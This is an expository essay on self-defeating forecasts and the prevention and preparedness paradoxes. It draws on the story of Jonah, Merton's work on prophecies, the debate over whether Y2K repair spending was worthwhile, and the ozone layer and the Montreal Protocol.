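# Self-defeating forecasts and the prevention paradox

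## What a self-defeating forecast is

A self-defeating forecast is one that turns out false because people hear it and change what they do. Forecasts of disaster are the usual case. Somebody predicts a famine, an epidemic or widespread computer failures, people act on the warning, and the disaster does not happen. Afterwards it is hard to tell whether the warning helped prevent the disaster or the danger was always small.

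One of the oldest examples is in the Hebrew Bible. God sends the prophet Jonah to Nineveh. In Biblia's *Jonah 3:1–4:11*, he walks a day's journey into the city and cries, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown." He states no condition under which the city would be spared. The people still fast and put on sackcloth, the king orders everyone to give up violence, and God, seeing this, spares the city. This makes Jonah so angry that he asks to die.

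Jonah says he is angry because he knew that God was merciful and would probably relent. Readers often take him to be angry at being proved wrong, and *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh?*, an essay on the biblical scholarship site TheTorah.com, connects the two explanations. A prophet loses his credibility when the doom he threatens doesn't come, and on this reading Jonah ran away because he foresaw that humiliation. The essay cites a rule in Deuteronomy that a prophet is false if what he announces does not happen, which would make Jonah a false prophet. One commentator in Sefaria's *Jonah*, a collection of Jewish commentaries in translation, disagrees. He argues that the people of Nineveh knew repentance would lift the decree, so they had no reason to call Jonah a false prophet.

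This disagreement is about whether Jonah's sentence was a prediction, in which case it was wrong, or a warning, in which case it served its purpose. The king of Nineveh was not sure which it was, since he asks "Who knoweth" whether God will turn from his anger.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the subject much of its modern vocabulary. In a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of social action, he observed that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes, and may fail for that reason. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that the misery of the working masses would grow. Socialist agitation based on that prediction helped workers organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the process Marx had foreseen.

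Twelve years later Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, took up the opposite case. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the belief come true. In a footnote, he described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much from the course it would have taken that the prophecy "fails to be borne out". He also noted that both ideas have limits, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

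Other scholars have since found the same effect and given it other names. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" of 1957. The plainer terms are *self-fulfilling forecast*, for one that comes true because people hear it and change what they do, and *self-defeating forecast*, for one that turns out false for the same reason.

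A forecast that a student will fail an exam can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Merton described the anxious student who is convinced that he will fail, spends more time worrying than studying, and fails. Another student hears from her teacher that she is going to fail, is alarmed, studies every evening, and passes. The forecast is the same in both cases, and whether it comes true depends on what the student can do about it and whether she does it.

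The outcome of a self-fulfilling or self-defeating forecast is poor evidence about the original claim. Merton noted that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will point to what happened as proof that they were right from the beginning, although the bank was solvent until the rumour started. Critics of a self-defeating forecast cite the outcome as proof that it was wrong, and they may be just as mistaken. The teacher may have been right about how the student would have done without the extra work.

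Some public forecasts remain accurate even after people react to them. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, though not every situation allows a useful one.

### Warnings and predictions

Much of the confusion about failed forecasts comes from mixing up two kinds of statement. An *unconditional forecast* gives the probability of an event given everything, including how people will respond. A *conditional forecast* gives that probability if some condition holds, for example if nobody does anything. A *warning* is a conditional forecast of harm, made so that people will prevent the condition from holding. "Prediction" on its own usually suggests an unconditional forecast.

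One person can honestly make both statements at once, with very different numbers. Suppose an agronomist thinks that a drought-stricken country has a 90% chance of famine if no relief arrives and a 10% chance if it does, and that relief is 80% likely. Her unconditional forecast weighs the two possibilities:

P(famine) = P(famine | relief) × P(relief) + P(famine | no relief) × P(no relief)

= 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26

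So she can, without contradicting herself, warn of a 90% chance of famine and also bet, at good odds, that there will be no famine. If the ships arrive and nobody starves, her 26% looks reasonable, but her 90% was never tested, because its condition never held. This makes warnings hard to grade with the scoring rules statisticians use, which compare a stated probability with what happened.

The 80% chance of relief may depend on what the agronomist tells the public. If she publishes only the reassuring 26%, the government may send fewer ships, and 26% will then be too low.

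In practice people seldom state the condition, so "there will be a famine" can be read as conditional or unconditional. Said to a minister who has ships, it probably means "there will be a famine unless you send grain". Said to a grain trader who wants to know what prices will do, it should already take into account any grain the minister is likely to send. Speakers also have a motive for leaving the condition out, because an unconditional warning is more alarming and more likely to move people. If the disaster then doesn't happen, the audience remembers an unconditional forecast, which seems to have been wrong.

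The ambiguity also lets someone who meant an unconditional prediction, and got it wrong, claim afterwards that it was a warning. The best check is whether, before the outcome was known, they named something that would prevent the harm and said it would work if people tried it. A forecaster who said at the time that no relief could arrive soon enough was making a prediction, and its failure counts against them.

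### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

People often use the term "prevention paradox" when they discuss prevented disasters. The term has two meanings, and the older one has nothing to do with forecasts.

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the prevention paradox in 1981. He argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. He later illustrated this with Down syndrome, which becomes more common as mothers get older. In his figures, about 78,000 of every 100,000 births were to mothers under 30, the group at lowest risk, with 0.7 cases per 1,000 births. Only about 1,000 were to mothers of 40 or over, whose risk was about twenty times higher. The younger mothers therefore had about 55 affected babies, half of all cases, while the older ones had about 14.

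A programme aimed only at high-risk people will therefore miss most cases. A programme that covers everybody may prevent many, but it offers very little to each participant, most of whom would have been fine anyway. This is the paradox as Rose stated it, and he thought it explained why people are hard to motivate. Epidemiologists still use the term this way. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population sample for 29 years and found that the paradox holds for dementia, because most future cases will arise among people whom doctors would consider at normal risk.

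The second meaning spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the German virologist Christian Drosten told *The Guardian* that Germans could see their hospitals were not overwhelmed and did not understand why their shops had to close. He called this the prevention paradox. Rose might have recognised the complaint, since he had himself remarked that grateful patients are few in a field where success is a non-event. *The paradox of prevention*, a piece on public health, also describes the paradox as the fact that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens". It gives the example of a hopeless television series in which viewers tune in to learn whether a woman's blood pressure is still down. This observation that successful prevention is invisible is different from the first meaning, which is a finding about where cases come from.

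The clearer name for the second meaning is the *preparedness paradox*, the mistake of concluding, after prevention has worked, that the danger was small. (General Omar Bradley also used this phrase in 1949, for the cost of keeping an army ready.) From here on, "prevention paradox" means Rose's finding and "preparedness paradox" means the mistake.

The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry (2020), in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, described the mistake as it was happening. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London had estimated that half a million people in Britain would die if the virus spread unchecked. After the government imposed a lockdown, the lead scientist, Neil Ferguson, lowered his estimate of the death toll, and sceptics announced that he had admitted to being wrong. Ferguson replied that his estimate for an unchecked epidemic had not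 changed, and that the new figure was lower because the lockdown was limiting the spread. Boudry argued that judging the lockdown requires comparing the actual deaths with the deaths that would have occurred without it.

He also granted that the original estimate might have been wrong because of a bad assumption or an error in the model. This matters because the preparedness paradox is by definition a mistake about prevention that worked. Anyone who accuses a sceptic of it is assuming that the danger was real and that the measures removed it, which is usually the point in dispute. The opposite mistake, crediting precautions with stopping a disaster that was never coming, has no popular name but is just as easy to make, and whoever paid for the precautions has a reason to make it. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make either mistake.

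### Why a predicted disaster may not come

Suppose the agronomist warns in spring that there will be famine by winter, and the winter passes without one. There are four possible explanations:

- **The warning caused its own prevention.** The government heard it, bought grain that it would not otherwise have bought, and the grain was enough.
- **Something else prevented the famine.** Merchants had already ordered grain for their own profit, or late rain rescued the harvest.
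- **The danger was never there.** The agronomist misjudged the crop or overlooked the stores that villages held.
- **The famine is only late.** Families got through the winter by eating their seed grain, and the hunger comes a year afterwards.

Only the first is a self-defeating forecast. The second covers different situations. If merchants fed the country, the agronomist was right about the danger, but her warning did not prevent the famine. If rain prevented it, there would have been no famine even if nobody had acted, so her conditional forecast was wrong too, though it may have been a sensible estimate given what anyone knew in spring. The fourth explanation is a particular problem for forecasts that, unlike Jonah's, have no deadline, because the forecaster can appeal to it indefinitely.

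Often, people who say that prevention worked and people who say that the warning was exaggerated are both partly right. The danger may have been half as large as the warning suggested, and prevention may have removed most of it.

Even the story of Nineveh is ambiguous about why the city was spared. The narrator rules out the third explanation by saying that God had meant to destroy the city and changed his mind when he saw what the people did. But in his closing speech to Jonah, God does not mention their repentance. He speaks of his pity for more than 120,000 people who cannot tell their right hand from their left, "and also much cattle". *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh?* recounts that this already puzzled the commentator Isaac Abravanel in the fifteenth century. The modern scholar Michael Fishbane answers that repentance only made forgiveness possible, and that pity was the real reason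 for it. If pity alone would have been enough, the city did not need Jonah's warning.

Historical cases come without a narrator, and three questions have to do the work instead.

*What exactly did the forecaster say?* The answer should include any condition, date and probability, in the original words where possible. People who later repeat a forecast tend to keep the most frightening number and leave out the condition attached to it.

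*What did people do because of the warning?* This includes only measures that the warning caused. Some measures in place after a warning began before it, and others would have been taken anyway for reasons of cost or convenience. People may also respond energetically and achieve nothing, so a strong response isn't evidence that it worked.

*What would have happened otherwise?* This is the counterfactual, and it is nearly always the hardest of the three because nobody can observe it. The usual substitute is a comparison with a place that was hit earlier or did less. Boudry describes how other European countries could see their own near future in Italy, which was about ten days ahead of them in the spring of 2020. Such comparisons can be very informative, but places differ in more than their precautions, and a warning that changes behaviour in one country has usually reached its neighbours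 too.

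## The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 computer problem, also known as Y2K or the millennium bug, came from a shortcut in the way many computers stored dates. During the 1990s experts warned that it could make systems fail worldwide when 1999 ended. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. People who worked on the repairs generally think they prevented serious damage. Sceptics think most of the money was wasted.

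### How the fault worked

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored only the last two digits of a year, because memory was expensive and they did not expect their programs to last until 2000. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that such a program stores 31 December 1999 as 991231 and the next day as 000101. Programs often sort dates, check which of two dates is earlier, or calculate the time between them, and each of these operations can give a wrong answer when one date is before 2000 and the other is in 2000 or later.

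Sorting by two-digit years puts records for January 2000 ahead of all those from 1999. Comparing dates makes a credit card that expires in 2000 look a century out of date. To find the age in 2000 of a child born in 1995, the program subtracts 95 from 00 and gets −95, or 95 if it ignores the minus sign. A similar error occurred at Berlin's German Opera, where payroll software denied some employees their family subsidies because their young children appeared to be 95 years old.

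The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, which meant changing every program and file that shared the data. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. Programmers could easily miss a place that needed the rule, and the rule stops working for dates after the window ends, which in this example is 2019. Many companies replaced their old systems instead.

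Payroll, accounting and insurance systems were the most exposed because they constantly calculate with dates. The more frightening predictions concerned *embedded systems*, the small computers built into lifts, power stations and medical equipment. A lift's computer may keep the date to schedule maintenance, but it does not use the year to move the lift between floors. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, adds that changing the battery in such a device would reset its date. A device that depended on the correct date would therefore have broken down long before 2000.

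Some embedded systems were vulnerable to date errors. Thomas describes an aluminium plant that shut down on 31 December 1996, damaging its equipment. Its control software subtracted the day of the year from 366, which gave zero on the last day of a leap year, and the software could not handle zero. But when the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, only about 83 used dates, and about 4% of those had a date problem.

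### What forecasters said

The best-known economic forecast came from Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell. In the summer of 1997 he put the chance of a severe global recession at 30%, and by the following spring he had raised it to 60%, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say* (1998) reported that he expected interruptions to tax collection, air traffic control and the power grid. In July 1998 he raised his recession estimate to 70%. He thought US output could fall by 5% over one to two years, starting in late 1999, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998).

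Yardeni's forecast of a 70% chance of recession was unconditional. He knew that people were repairing their systems but thought they were doing it too slowly. He hoped a worldwide crash programme would make the recession milder, but he did not say it would prevent one. A single outcome cannot refute a 70% probability, but he cannot fairly claim afterwards that he had only been issuing a warning.

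John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's council on the problem, made both a conditional and an unconditional forecast. Quiggin quotes the conditional one, that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did more than they had done by about the start of 1998. His unconditional forecast was mild. Shortly before the date change, he told a conference that economists expected an effect of only 0.2% or 0.3% on US output and no recession, as Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession* reported. The two forecasts are consistent because he expected the repairs to work.

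Engineers tended to be less alarmed than Yardeni. In *The Millennium Bug*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) recalls the odds he gave his university in July 1998, which he describes as fairly typical of engineers working on the problem. He gave a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. He thought the most likely trouble was disruption caused indirectly by business failures abroad, to which he gave a 60% chance.

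By 1999 officials were also worried about other countries' preparations. In September a special committee of the US Senate reported that American preparations were going well but that Italy, Russia, China and several oil-producing countries were far behind. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* (1999) quotes the committee's prediction that severe disruptions to supply chains were "likely to occur" and might cause a low-to-moderate economic downturn. The committee also thought petrol prices might rise, but the US Energy Department doubted this. In November a British private-sector body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

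More accurate forecasts were available at the time. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under United Nations auspices, says in its final report that from September 1999 it had predicted few if any serious disruptions. It also found that national coordinators had almost always predicted the outcome better than outsiders, who dismissed the coordinators' reassurances as self-serving. The center was reviewing its own work, but its explanation is plausible. The coordinators knew which repairs their countries had finished, while public reports were often weeks or months out of date.

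### What people did and what it cost

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem. Two research firms gave higher estimates for the US, one of $134 billion and the other of $150 to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $200 billion to $500 billion, with another at $320 billion. The lowest is from the Cooperation Center and covers only private organisations, and the highest is from a *Newsweek* journalist. Thomas gives a range of $300 to $500 billion but warns that the evidence behind it is poor.

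The warnings did not cause all of this spending. The New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year repair project by the end of 1996, so it must have started well before most people had heard of the problem. The Commerce Department pointed out that some of the money went on new computers that organisations would have bought eventually anyway.

The alarm clearly caused a great deal of work, though. From about 1997, auditors told companies that they could not approve accounts without assurances about the companies' computers. Abroad, the work began very late. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in a second meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had started a serious national effort.

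### The case that the repairs worked

In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. The committee had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare, so it was not neutral, but good independent evidence supports part of its conclusion.

The best evidence comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock forward before repairing it, because these showed directly what the date change would have done. Thomas collects several examples. In 1997 Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system locked up, nobody could get in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours stopped. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried the same thing in 1998, its reactor shut down. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards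 expiring after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards until shops had better machines. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired.

In *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000), a senior computing manager at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's said that the tills and crucial parts of the supply chain would have "stopped dead" without repairs.

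These examples show that important systems would have failed, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm would have followed. Shutting itself down is the safest way for a reactor to fail, and the managers at Chrysler could presumably have found a way to open the doors. The damage would have depended on how long each fault took to fix and how many happened at once.

Some systems failed despite the repairs. The US government paid $50 million in Medicare claims a day late. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, as if a film were a hundred years overdue. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process intelligence from its satellites for two and a half hours.

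Nobody knows how many faults there were. Companies had no reason to announce them, and 32 countries told the Cooperation Center that they had none, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of those countries. Even the accounts of faults at nuclear power stations differ. The Senate committee listed mostly minor faults, with one large loss of output in Ukraine, while Thomas listed 15 reactor shutdowns. The committee admitted that it could not confirm each incident or be sure that the date had caused it.

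### The case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin was a public sceptic before 2000, and his 2005 paper presents the opposing case in detail. He accepts that some repairs were worthwhile, but argues that the right policy for most systems was *fix on failure*, which means leaving a system alone and repairing it if it breaks, as people do with most software faults. He would have made exceptions only for a few systems that a business cannot run without and that must always be available.

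Quiggin's main evidence is that small firms, schools and whole countries that had largely ignored the problem had few difficulties in January 2000. *U.S. Senate Y2K Report* (Apatow, 1999) excerpts the Senate committee's September 1999 report, which cited a survey in which 28% of American small businesses planned to do nothing. No wave of business failures followed. Koskinen's council replied that small firms had probably fixed their faults quickly without telling anyone. Quiggin regards this as an admission that fix on failure had worked.

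Anderson's survey of Cambridge University supports him, and hindsight could not have shaped it, because Anderson published it three weeks before the date change. The university has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which between them run laboratories, treat patients and house students. Staff listed their systems and tested them or asked the suppliers about them. They found real faults, and the university replaced some laboratory instruments and alarm systems. But Anderson concluded that none of the faults found so far would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January. The typical small business owner, who was doing nothing, seemed to him to be acting quite rationally.

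Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available early enough to save money. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and software that processes future dates would also reach the new dates early. Gartner, a consulting firm, had estimated that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so by that ratio none would be expected in 2000 either.

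This argument works better for some systems than for others. Accounting software handles future dates, so a quiet 1999 was good evidence about such software, especially in firms that had not repaired it. Embedded systems mostly react to the current date, and Gartner expected their failures to cluster at the new year, so a quiet 1999 was weak evidence about power stations. It was also weak evidence about firms that had already repaired their systems, since those systems would have been quiet either way.

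One weakness of fix on failure, which Quiggin does not fully answer, is that some faults are hard to notice. The most harmful fault Thomas describes involved laboratory software in nine British hospitals. From January 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The software otherwise ran normally, and staff discovered the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

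Large organisations also could not always repair a fault quickly. In the 1980s Anderson had worked for a bank whose new accounting package used two-digit years, and he knew from experience that major changes to such software could take years. Sainsbury's, for example, could hardly have closed its shops while programmers looked for the problem.

Quiggin thinks incentives explain why so few people argued for spending less. A manager who recommended full repair would look wise if systems elsewhere failed, and could credit the repairs if nothing did. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for any breakdown. In the United States, a company that skipped repairs and then suffered a failure would almost certainly have lost in court, while nobody sued companies for spending too much. Quiggin suggests this is partly why the alarm was greatest in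 English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are more common.

These incentives explain how organisations could have overspent without anyone being dishonest, but they cannot show that organisations did overspend, because managers would have had the same incentives if the danger had been real. Advocates of repair also made one testable prediction, that unprepared countries would suffer. Little went wrong in those countries, and advocates could not credit this to repairs that they had said those countries were not making.

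### Why unprepared countries were unharmed

The Senate committee admitted that it was surprised by the calm abroad, and its final report offered four reasons:

1. It had been hard to find out how much other countries depended on computers and how well they had prepared.
2. Countries that started late did more repair work in the last two months of 1999 than anyone expected, using methods that others had already developed.
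3. Multinational companies fixed their foreign operations, and this improved preparation in the countries where they worked.
4. Backup plans worked well. Many organisations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty to deal with faults as they appeared.

The second and third reasons mean that the countries that looked unprepared were better prepared than they seemed. The fourth supports Quiggin's argument, since having staff ready to repair faults as they appear is a careful form of "fix on failure". The committee also mentioned that many countries had set their clocks back, which postponed the problem at very little cost.

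There is good evidence that starting late was cheaper. According to the Cooperation Center, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, it fell to a few cents because automated tools became very good at the job. Late starters also learned from others which equipment was safe to ignore. A twentieth-anniversary article in The Conversation adds that software companies distributed their corrections worldwide, so customers who had done nothing themselves still benefited. If so, what happened to unprepared firms doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had been unprepared.

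Quiggin answers that free-riding is hard to reconcile with the original warnings, according to which each organisation had to check vast numbers of individual devices. Nobody in America could do that for an Italian hospital. He also asks why, if free-riding did work, Australia shouldn't have done it too. Not every country could have waited, since somebody had to develop the tools and test the equipment first, but a single country would probably have done well to start later and do less.

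Italy is the main test case because it was a rich, heavily computerised country with a reputation for doing almost nothing about the problem. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999. After 1 January 2000, sceptics said that the Italian government had spent only £1.6 million. According to Goodwin, Gartner replied that this figure covered only the cost of running the coordination office and left out billions spent by ministries and businesses.

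Cooperation Center figures reproduced by Thomas allow a rough comparison of spending. In 1999 Italy spent about $2.5 billion and the United States about $34 billion. The center had no count of each country's computers, so it divided the spending by the number of telephone lines, which gave $97 per line in Italy and $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude substitute for computers, and the figures leave out earlier years, when American organisations did much of their work.

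Even so, Italy did prepare. It spent perhaps half as much as the United States by this measure, but later and at lower prices, so it may have done more than half as much work. It also had some failures. Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari lost its data for 1999. The comparison suggests that a country could spend much less than the United States and come to little harm, but it cannot show what would have happened without any repairs.

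### Judging the forecast in parts

Part of the disagreement comes from treating Y2K as a single forecast. It was really several, and they turned out differently.

The forecast about embedded chips would have been wrong even without repairs. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. The chips had been that reliable all along, so repairs cannot explain the more than thousandfold difference. The Cooperation Center thinks people too rarely asked what a "failure" would do. In an embedded system, it often meant a wrong date in a report while the machine kept working.

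It is harder to say whether experts should have known this sooner. Anyone who thought about it could have made Quiggin's argument about batteries. But the center says that at the start nobody knew where in a power station or chemical plant a date might matter, and engineers had to test equipment to find out. Some of the money that now looks wasted paid for those tests.

The fear that one failure would set off others across connected networks also looks mistaken. Thomas, who strongly defends the repairs, accepts that systems depended on each other less tightly than people had feared. The faults that occurred did not spread. This only partly tests the fear, because thousands of simultaneous faults might have overwhelmed staff who could easily manage a few.

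The predictions of a recession and of serious disruption abroad were unconditional, and they were wrong. The Senate committee made its prediction only a hundred days before 1 January 2000, when most of the repairs that would ever be made were finished or under way. The committee misjudged both how much work other countries were doing and how badly they needed it.

The forecast about business software in large organisations is the best supported. Without repairs, many payroll, banking and retail systems would have stopped or produced wrong results. The warnings helped prevent these failures, though nobody knows whether the harm would have lasted days or months.

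Later reassessments have narrowed the disagreement slightly but not ended it. CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*, written ten years later, reports that most of the software that programmers checked needed no change or only a simple workaround. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind. But when programmers objected in the comments, he agreed that for big organisations with critical systems "the remediation effort was a success". He objected to the use of the same approach in offices with no critical systems, where officials had staff checking the microwave ovens. One reader, who had worked on a Y2K project, replied that a team could check a hundred systems, find nothing, and then discover a fault in the next one that might be trivial or far-reaching.

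Quiggin also notes that almost no serious peer-reviewed research has examined what the repairs achieved. The Australian government's report on an estimated A$12 billion of national spending was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. A proper study would have needed data on which systems organisations had repaired, which they had left alone, and what happened to each. Anderson complained in December 1999 that many organisations had spent a fortune on the problem and refused to share what they had found.

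## The depletion of the ozone layer

The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would gradually destroy it. A few countries restricted CFCs in the 1970s, and nearly every country did so after 1987. A severe seasonal loss appeared over Antarctica, but the large worldwide loss that scientists feared did not happen.

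The evidence about what would have happened without intervention is much better here than for Y2K, because scientists have spent half a century measuring the chemicals, the ozone and the reactions between them.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they do not burn, are not very poisonous and hardly react with anything. In *Nature* in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability was also the danger. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet radiation there is strong enough to split them, which releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then go through two reactions:

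Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, a free oxygen atom collides with the chlorine monoxide and releases the chlorine. Because the reactions don't use up the chlorine, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine, which comes from the halons in some fire extinguishers, does the same thing far more efficiently.

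CFCs damage the ozone layer long after they are emitted, because gases take about four to six years to travel from the ground to the upper stratosphere, and CFCs then persist for decades. Waiting for visible damage before acting would therefore have meant accepting much more damage.

### How the estimates rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. These forecasts assumed that the world would go on releasing CFCs at a constant rate. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) cites another estimate from 1979, which gave a loss of 15% to 18% if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere.

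The estimates fell mainly because laboratories remeasured the speed of individual reactions, not because people had acted on earlier estimates. A new value for one reaction could greatly change the result. By 1984 a reasonable observer might have concluded that the original warning was exaggerated, since the expected loss was small and nobody had convincingly shown that ozone was declining.

### The hole that no model had predicted

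In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. By October 1984 ozone there was more than 30% below its level in the 1960s. Scientists now define an ozone hole as an area where total ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead. The global average in 1980 was about 310.

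The models had failed to predict the hole because they included only reactions between gases. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Stable chlorine compounds turn into reactive ones on the surfaces of the cloud particles. When sunlight returns in spring, the reactive chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. By 2000, balloon measurements showed that it was destroying all the ozone at the altitude where ozone is normally most plentiful.

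Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but the forecasts based on their theory badly underestimated the loss over Antarctica. Anyone who dismissed the danger in 1984 because the official estimate was low would have been relying on a model that lacked the most important reactions.

### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

The earliest restrictions on CFCs were based on forecasts alone, before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. In the mid-1970s many American consumers stopped buying spray cans, and some manufacturers gave up CFCs voluntarily. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. Some companies might have switched anyway, because other propellants were often cheaper, but the timing suggests that the warning was the main reason.

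These measures reduced CFC production, but only temporarily. Production had been growing by 12% to 17% a year before 1974. World production of the two main CFCs then fell for several years but rose again in the early 1980s as manufacturers used more of them in refrigeration, foam and electronics.

In March 1985, two months before the paper on the Antarctic hole was published, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987, the first worldwide agreement to require cuts, committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

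The hole's influence on the Protocol is harder to judge. The hole alarmed the public, but scientists were still arguing about its cause, and the aircraft measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine were released only after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that for this reason the hole had not affected the talks. The Protocol's main scientific basis was a 1985 international assessment that described CFCs and halons as a serious threat to the ozone layer. Negotiators were probably responding mostly to forecasts, though the hole may have made the Protocol easier for politicians to accept.

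The later steps were based more on observation. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50% cut into an almost complete phase-out. By then scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole and had measured smaller losses over populated regions. Without the amendments, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under the 1987 terms.

*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) attributes the decline to action by citizens and business leaders as well as to the treaty.

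### The "world avoided" simulation

Newman and colleagues asked what would have happened if nobody had ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals. They used a NASA model that divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, with 55 layers reaching up to 80 kilometres, and tracks 35 gases. The model must calculate chemistry, temperature and winds together because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. Losing ozone therefore changes the temperature and winds, which then affect how much more ozone is lost.

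They ran the model in four ways. The first run used actual emissions up to 2004, to check the model against measurements. The second used the emissions expected under the treaty, and the third held chlorine at its 1960 level. The fourth, which they called the "world avoided", represented a world in which Molina and Rowland never gave their warning. It started in 1974 and assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% every year until 2065.

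Growth of 3% a year adds up to a great deal over nine decades, as the middle column of the table shows.

| Year | Production compared with 1974 | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 4 times | Global ozone is 17% below its 1980 level, and a hole forms over the Arctic in spring |
| 2040 | About 7 times | The average for the whole planet is below 220 Dobson units, the threshold for an ozone hole |
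| 2065 | About 15 times | Global ozone is 67% below its 1980 level |

The Antarctic hole, which in reality closes every summer, lasts all year in the simulation from about 2030. The most surprising result is that ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere declines only slowly until about 2052 and then almost disappears within six years. By then, changes in the winds have cooled the region enough to start the same reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. The loss of ozone cools the air further, which speeds up the reactions.

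The team also calculated how much ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground at noon on a clear July day in the middle northern latitudes, where much of the world's population lives. The UV index, which measures how quickly sunlight burns skin, approaches 15 by 2040 and passes 30 by 2065. The time light skin takes to show a burn falls from about 15 minutes to about 5. DNA-damaging radiation increases by about 550% between 1980 and 2065, which would cause many more skin cancers.

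The simulation also allows a rough check of the 1979 estimate, whose condition was never met. Measured chlorine in the upper stratosphere was only about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006, including the natural background, and was already falling. In the simulation, chlorine reaches 9 parts per billion in about 2019, when the ozone loss is close to 17%. The 1979 estimate of 15% to 18% for a smaller amount of chlorine therefore looks somewhat high but not far off.

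### How far to trust the simulation

The chemistry is the strongest part. Laboratories have measured the reactions, and when the team ran the model with real emissions, it reproduced past ozone levels fairly well. It calculated peak chlorine at 3.4 parts per billion, close to the measured value, and matched the observed decline of 0.8% a year. A simpler model that treated the chemistry and winds differently produced very similar losses after 2000, including the collapse in the tropics.

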